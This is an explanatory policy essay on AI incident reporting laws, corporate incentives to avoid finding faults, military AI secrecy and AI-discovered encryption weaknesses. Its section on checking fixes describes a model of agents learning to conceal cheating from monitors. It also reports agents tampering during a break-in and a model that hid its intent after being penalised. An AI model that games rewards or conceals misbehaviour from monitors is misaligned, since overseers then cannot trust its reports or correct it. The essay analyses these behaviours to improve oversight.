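Wei and Heim break down the design of a reporting system into seven choices. They drew these from research on AI and on nine industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. Applying their framework to the two AI laws and NASA's aviation scheme gives this comparison:

| Choice | California | EU code | NASA's scheme |
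|---|---|---|---|
| Main goal | Warning officials and holding companies to account | Warning officials and holding companies to account | Learning |
| Who reports to whom | Developers, and optionally the public, to a state office | Developers to the AI Office and national authorities | Anyone involved in flying to NASA |
| Type of incident | Safety and security | Safety, security and rights | Safety |
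| How far the danger must have developed | Usually actual harm | Actual harm, with some data on near misses | Hazards and near misses |
| Voluntary or mandatory | Mandatory | Voluntary code for meeting a mandatory duty | Voluntary |
| Who knows the reporter's name | The state | The authorities | NASA, until it removes the name |
| What happens next | Officials review reports and may pass them to other parts of government | Officials can ask for more information and access to models | NASA sends alerts and publishes anonymous accounts |

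The two AI laws are similar to each other and very different from NASA's scheme. Because reporting systems for learning and for accountability tend to need opposite designs, Wei and Heim suggest that governments may need a separate system for each. On this view, the main gap is that no government has created a second, voluntary system to collect reports of near misses, most of which the present laws exclude.

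People in different roles may also need a way to report. The American aviation regulator runs at least eight voluntary programmes for different groups of workers, and one study estimated that its systems captured 91 per cent of collisions between airliners and wildlife. Evidence of AI incidents is also spread across different organisations. OpenAI's staff saw the first message board, a wiki moderator saw unwanted posts, and Hugging Face's security software detected the break-in. A single system that accepted reports of all three might have helped someone notice what they had in common.

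But the wildlife figure is an optimistic guide to how many AI incidents would be reported. A bird strike often leaves a dent and a carcass, and the airline gains little by hiding it. An agent's misbehaviour may leave only a log entry on a private computer, and the people who read the entry may disagree about whether the misbehaviour was an incident.

Volunteers already record AI incidents in public databases, but Wei and Heim consider these insufficient because companies and governments have not committed to them and the entries often lack the detail that engineers need. The Future Society, a nonprofit, wants a national database that companies could report to, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025). *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology,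 proposes that companies should have to report certain incidents to an independent body, as part of a system covering many industries.

An independent body would be less tempted than a company to decide that an event doesn't count as an incident. It would also need staff with the expertise to understand the reports and the time to read them. Otherwise, asking companies to report more near misses would achieve little. The experts who led the drafting of the EU code's safety chapter wanted the AI Office's safety unit expanded to 100 people and complained that its existing staff constantly faced urgent deadlines.

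### Do penalties discourage companies from looking?

A reporting law could make companies less willing to look for problems. The Californian and European deadlines begin only when a company learns about an incident, so a company that doesn't find one has no deadline to meet. Searching hard may mean having to send regulators reports that lead to lawsuits, delays and bad publicity.

Suppose that finding and reporting a fault costs a company 5 units, and that an undiscovered fault has a 2 per cent chance of causing an accident that costs the company 100. The expected cost of an undiscovered fault is then only 2, so the company saves money by not looking, even if the accident would cost the public far more than 100. If a confidential system cut the cost of finding and reporting to 1, the company would do better to look.

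There is little direct evidence that AI companies reason this way. The disputed claim that OpenAI's legal advisers resisted a wider investigation would be an example if true. But companies also have strong reasons to look for problems, because misbehaving models can damage their own systems and drive away customers.

SB 53 sets a fine for failing to report an incident on time, not for having one. The EU code states that reporting a serious incident "is not an admission of wrongdoing". These provisions remove one deterrent to reporting, but others remain. Neither law protects a company from lawsuits over an incident it reports, and OpenAI already faces a class-action lawsuit over the Hugging Face break-in.

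Governments can also require companies to look for incidents. Signatories to the EU code promise to keep track of relevant information before a serious incident occurs, because it may otherwise be lost or overwritten. They also have to check sources such as media reports, social media and research papers. The law firm act legal says in *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* that these obligations go well beyond reporting incidents as they arise. They make it harder for a company to deliberately avoid learning about incidents, though regulators would still have to judge whether it had searched hard enough.

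California relies more on companies' own promises. Large developers must publish a framework explaining how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents, and they can be fined for not following it. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking this rule by releasing models without assigning the risk ratings promised in its framework, including one for loss of control. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that OpenAI said it was confident it had complied.

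Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, said of AI companies that it is "totally up to them to choose what the rules are". Because a company can be fined for falling short of the monitoring it promises, it has an incentive to promise little. A minimum standard for monitoring would reduce that incentive.

Outsiders can also make it riskier for a company to remain ignorant of its own incidents. Anyone may report a critical safety incident to California, so the researchers who found the German wiki could have sent their evidence to the state. Officials must review reports from developers, but they only "may" review those from the public.

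### Checking whether a fix worked

Penalising an AI model during training can also teach it to hide its misbehaviour, so a company may honestly report that it has fixed a problem when it has not. Hochberg, an evolutionary biologist, analyses this with a mathematical model of training.

In his model, an AI agent faces a task it cannot solve honestly. It can give up, cheat openly or cheat in a way that its monitor is less likely to notice. Successful cheating earns a reward of 1, and the penalty takes this reward away when the monitor catches the agent. If *d* is the chance of being caught, *k* the cost of cheating and *c* the extra cost of concealment, the expected payoffs are:

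- open cheating: 1 − *d*(open) − *k*
- concealed cheating: 1 − *d*(concealed) − *k* − *c*
- giving up: 0

Suppose the monitor catches 90 per cent of open cheating and 50 per cent of concealed cheating, while *k* is 0.05 and *c* is 0.10. Open cheating yields 0.05 and concealed cheating yields 0.35, so training favours concealment. If the agent switches completely to concealed cheating, the monitor flags 50 per cent of these tasks instead of 90 per cent, and the developer may think the fix has worked although the agent is cheating just as often. Giving up would be the better choice only if the monitor caught more than 85 per cent of concealed cheating.

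Hochberg finds that developers can avoid this by removing the reward for all cheating, for example by fixing the flaw that makes it possible. They can also reward an agent for honestly reporting that it cannot solve a task, if the reward is large enough and they check some of the reports. Similarly, American pilots can avoid a penalty by reporting a mistake.

The result comes from a simplified model, and Hochberg does not claim it explains the July break-in. The agents discussed their tampering openly in their written reasoning, so the incident does not show that training taught them to conceal it. But in an earlier experiment he cites, a model penalised when a monitor caught it cheating kept cheating and eventually stopped revealing its intent.

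He therefore proposes that companies report to an independent body their incidents, the fixes they applied, and independent checks of whether the fixes worked. California's form does not have to mention a fix. The EU code requires companies to describe their response and the root cause, but its reporting rules do not require an independent check. The outside auditors in the White House accord could perform one, but the companies have promised to send the findings only to their own boards.

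## Government secrecy over military and security-related AI

A company that hides an incident may have to answer to a court or to officials enforcing a reporting law. A government can lawfully hide one by classifying it, sometimes with good reason. An enemy could use a report on how to confuse targeting software, and criminals could use a description of a flaw in the encryption that protects bank transfers. But the people who could fix the fault may also lack the clearance to learn about it.

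### Military software and the people who use it

In the last days of the 1991 Gulf War, a Scud missile hit an American barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 soldiers. A Patriot battery failed to intercept it because a timing error in the battery's software made its tracking less precise the longer the computer ran. Technical specialists knew about the error and had written a correction, but they had not treated it as urgent because they doubted that anyone would run the computer that long without restarting it.

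The political scientist Jeffrey Ding tells this story in *Machine Failing* (2024) to argue that normal accident theory and high reliability theory start too late, because they cover what armed forces do with a system once they have it. Ding looks at how contractors wrote the software. The Pentagon has typically bought software in a fixed sequence of requirements, design, development, testing and deployment. Future users usually give their views only near the end, when changing the design is slow and expensive. Ding expects this to produce confusing controls, dangers that nobody discovers, and faults that users point out but nobody fixes. An Army psychologist recalled that an insect could have changed the settings on an early Patriot control panel by landing on it. The Army used the panel anyway because it had already spent so much on it.

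Ding's cases include three accidents. The US warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, Patriot batteries in Iraq hit friendly aircraft in 2003, and the destroyer *John McCain* collided with a tanker in 2017, killing ten sailors. The Navy at first blamed the *McCain*'s crew, but in its own review it later criticised designers for adding automation "without considering the effect" on trained operators. In his fourth case, the 2021 airlift from Kabul, he finds that repeatedly revising software reduced the risks.

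Four cases are too few to show how often late advice from users causes accidents. Ding also goes too far when he says that a better-organised Army could not have prevented the failure at Dhahran. The specialists could easily have sent every battery a blunt instruction to restart its computer regularly.

Secrecy can widen the gap that Ding describes, because a contractor's programmer may not have clearance to read how a weapon's software failed in combat. In the Patriot's case, though, nobody seems to have hidden the fault from its crews for security reasons.

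### Less correction from outside

Scott Sullivan, a law professor at the US Military Academy, argues in *Military AI as 'Abnormal' Technology* (2026) that military AI escapes much of the correction that civilian AI receives. A judge can notice when a chatbot invents a legal citation, and rejected applicants can sue when a hiring program discriminates. With military AI, classification keeps the data from independent experts, and the state secrets privilege can keep evidence out of court. Israel's targeting systems helped its forces go from identifying 50 targets a year in Gaza to 100 a day, but outsiders cannot establish how often the systems were wrong.

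Even people with access to classified information may not know whether a strike was a mistake, because commanders often cannot find out for certain whom they hit and have reasons to call a doubtful decision correct. The Pentagon's AI strategy adds pressure to move quickly. It treats moving too slowly as a greater danger than "imperfect alignment", and exercises that make no meaningful use of AI may have their resources reviewed. An officer who reports that an AI system is unreliable could therefore seem to be resisting the strategy.

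Sullivan's own evidence suggests a limit to this argument. A Ukrainian programme lets foreign arms companies test weapons at the front and gives them performance data and experts' comments almost immediately. Users can therefore tell developers about faults despite military secrecy, which mainly keeps that information from independent critics and from other forces whose systems may have the same fault.

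Little is public about how the US military records AI failures. When people die, the military has to disclose some information, as it did after the *McCain* collision. But if a targeting program picks the wrong building and an analyst notices in time, the public may never hear of it. Sullivan writes that the ways military AI systems fail are shielded from the public and scholars.

### The cryptography findings of December 2026

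Encryption protects messages and payments with mathematical problems that computers cannot solve in a useful time. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that researchers testing unreleased models had separately found weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. According to the joint statement (Anthropic, 2026), the weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. They do not affect the newer "post-quantum" standards, which are designed to withstand future quantum computers.

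The companies told the US government first. Jim VandeHei reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (2026) that, in private talks under way since the summer, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told officials they were making much faster progress than expected. They had not broken the encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The agencies they told included the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects the government's own.

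The public first heard on 2 December, when the NSA and two other agencies said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use". Officials and the companies have released some facts and withheld others. The companies have not explained each choice, so the last column here is an inference:

| Information | Public by 8 December? | Would it help an attacker? |
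|---|---|---|
| That the weaknesses exist | Yes | Somewhat, by showing that a search can succeed |
| Who found them | Yes | Somewhat, by telling spies whose computers to target |
| Which algorithms have them | No | Yes, by narrowing the search |
| How to exploit them | No | Yes, greatly |
| When the companies found them | Only "in recent months" | Probably not much |

This secrecy may well protect the public. Replacing encryption takes a long time, and even Anthropic and OpenAI don't expect to finish replacing their own until the first half of 2027. The companies also had little reason to hide the flaws out of embarrassment, since the flaws were in other people's mathematics and finding them was impressive. In July, Anthropic had published attacks on two other algorithms in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), which it said did not affect any systems in use. Anthropic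 therefore seems to have decided what to withhold based on how dangerous publication would be.

The missing dates are harder to justify. The companies say they reported the weaknesses "promptly", but outsiders can't check this without knowing when the companies found them.

### What the silence cost

The official warnings were confusing. The NSA's release, quoted in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026), described a "significant threat", while its joint statement with the other agencies said there was no "immediate and widespread threat". Both can be true because adversaries are already storing encrypted messages to read later, which endangers a military secret that must last twenty years more than a card payment. But few readers could have worked this out, and cryptocurrency prices plunged. An American official told Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (*The world is not ending*, 2026)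 that people did not need to hoard food.

In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (2026), the security and privacy researcher Christopher Soghoian describes how people guessed at what officials had not disclosed. The agency responsible for civilian encryption standards did not say which algorithms were affected. As he understands it, experts who knew the details had promised to keep them secret. The head of the internet company Cloudflare, who said his firm had been briefed, advised people to assume that the two main families of current public-key encryption were affected. Soghoian worries that frightened organisations will replace their encryption too hastily and cause failures.

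Secrecy about the algorithms may not have lasted. The NSA had published guidance telling operators of sensitive networks which encryption methods to remove. The cryptographer Filippo Valsorda inferred from that list that the discovery might be a way to break a widely used type of encryption without a quantum computer. He may be wrong, but a hostile government could make the same inference. Officials cannot easily tell the public which methods to replace without revealing which are weak.

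### Pausing research

The New York Times reported on 3 December that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and to confine any further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) says the request came weeks before the public warning. VandeHei also reports a request to pause and says it is unclear whether every company complied. He adds that some intelligence officials feared China might steal the work.

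The NSA disputed the reports on 8 December (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*). The newspaper's sources were anonymous, and the companies' joint statement does not mention a request, so outsiders cannot tell what, if anything, the government requested.

Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for her work on the foundations of cryptography, argues against slowing cryptographic research in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026). She thinks researchers should disclose dangerous findings carefully, especially when defenders need time to respond, but she distinguishes this from slowing discovery. People trust an encryption method because many experts have tried to break it and failed, and nobody can assume that a mathematical discovery will stay inside one country or a few companies.

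Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has a commercial interest in the subject. Her argument is still persuasive, because two companies independently found weaknesses within months of each other, which suggests that others could too. The best counterargument is the officials' fear of theft. If Chinese researchers are far from finding the weaknesses themselves, stolen American research could give them the answer sooner. Tighter security would reduce that danger without stopping the research, and the companies say they have restricted access to the findings.

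### A time limit on silence

Software engineers customarily handle dangerous secrets through coordinated vulnerability disclosure. Someone who finds a flaw tells the software's maker privately and agrees to stay silent while the maker repairs it, usually until a fixed date. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for such flaws, normally allows 90 days. The deadline puts pressure on a maker that would prefer to do nothing, because the flaw will become public whether or not the maker has fixed it. In 2025 the team also began announcing, within a week of reporting a flaw, the product's name and the deadline, but no technical details.

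Keeping a weakness secret also becomes less useful with time. Suppose, for illustration, that a hostile government has a 5 per cent chance each month of finding the weakness by itself. The chance that it has found it is 26 per cent after six months and 71 per cent after two years (1 − 0.95^24). By then, secrecy mostly keeps the weakness from people who might defend themselves against it.

A 90-day limit would be too short for the December findings, because no single maker can repair a flaw in mathematics and thousands of organisations have to replace their encryption. Britain's schedule allows until the end of 2030 for even the highest-priority systems. But the companies' statement gives no date for publishing the methods. The companies could at least commit to reviewing the secrecy at fixed intervals and explaining any extension.

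A deadline matters more when a government helps decide what to publish, as it did here. The NSA can use a weakness that others do not know about to read foreign messages. Soghoian thinks the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, the government's procedure for weighing this benefit against public safety, favours secrecy and probably does not cover attacks on the mathematics of encryption. He also asks whether the NSA already knew of these weaknesses. No public evidence shows whether it did, but in December, at least, the agency urged people to abandon the vulnerable methods, which would make any secret attack on them less useful.

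### Secret rules for testing models

The US administration also keeps its rules for testing AI models secret. By 1 August 2026, it had finished a voluntary framework for reviewing advanced models before release, but would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would use it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*).

Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit, sued for the records. In September the government released 132 pages. According to Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, these revealed the framework only "very partly". On 30 October the government withheld a further 30 records in full, including the seven-page framework itself. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) reports that officials said they could not release even part of any record.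 For the framework, they cited exemptions for classified information, material protected by other laws, and privileged internal documents.

Some of this secrecy may be justified. A company that knew the exact tests could train its model to pass them, and a test of whether a model will help with weapons might reveal what officials fear most. But the nonprofit had also asked which law authorised the framework and who the government's "trusted partners" were, and it is hard to see how naming the law would help an attacker.

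The secrecy matters more if reviewers can block or delay models. VandeHei reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models and compares the NSA's role to "a secret regulatory regime", though he thinks the government has handled the encryption problem well. If reviewers delay a model because it behaved dangerously in a test, other developers' models may have the same fault. Because the rules are secret, outsiders cannot tell whether the reviewers would warn those developers.

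### Details, events and cleared inspectors

Officials can often admit that a dangerous event happened while withholding the details. The December announcement did this imperfectly but still gave organisations a reason to act. Hiding the event is harder to defend, because nobody outside can then ask whether anyone has fixed the cause. But an army might reasonably wait before announcing that a particular drone failed last week, since an enemy could learn from the news that jamming it had worked. Yearly totals of AI failures by type would usually reveal much less.

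Inspectors with clearance could examine what the public cannot. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*, reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre learned of the encryption discovery from the United States through classified channels, and that its chief technology officer then confirmed it was new and valid. This gave the public a second opinion without exposing the method, though the officer did not explain how his agency had checked. The agency also shares intelligence with the NSA, which makes it less independent than an inspector who answers to a legislature.

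Inspectors would need both clearance and automatic reports of AI incidents from units, since they cannot ask about an event they have never heard of. Strategic Air Command kept its bomber over Thule secret from civilian officials who had clearance, on the ground that they did not need to know, and nobody told the 2014 nuclear reviewers about the damaged missile.

They would also have to pass on lessons to people without clearance. Sometimes an instruction without an explanation is enough. A network operator can remove an encryption method without knowing how to break it, and a Patriot crew could have restarted its computer without understanding the timing error. But Chernobyl's operators were told a limit on control rods without the full reason for it, and they misjudged the danger of breaking it. Similarly, an analyst who supervises a targeting program has to know when it tends to be wrong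 to tell which of its suggestions to doubt.
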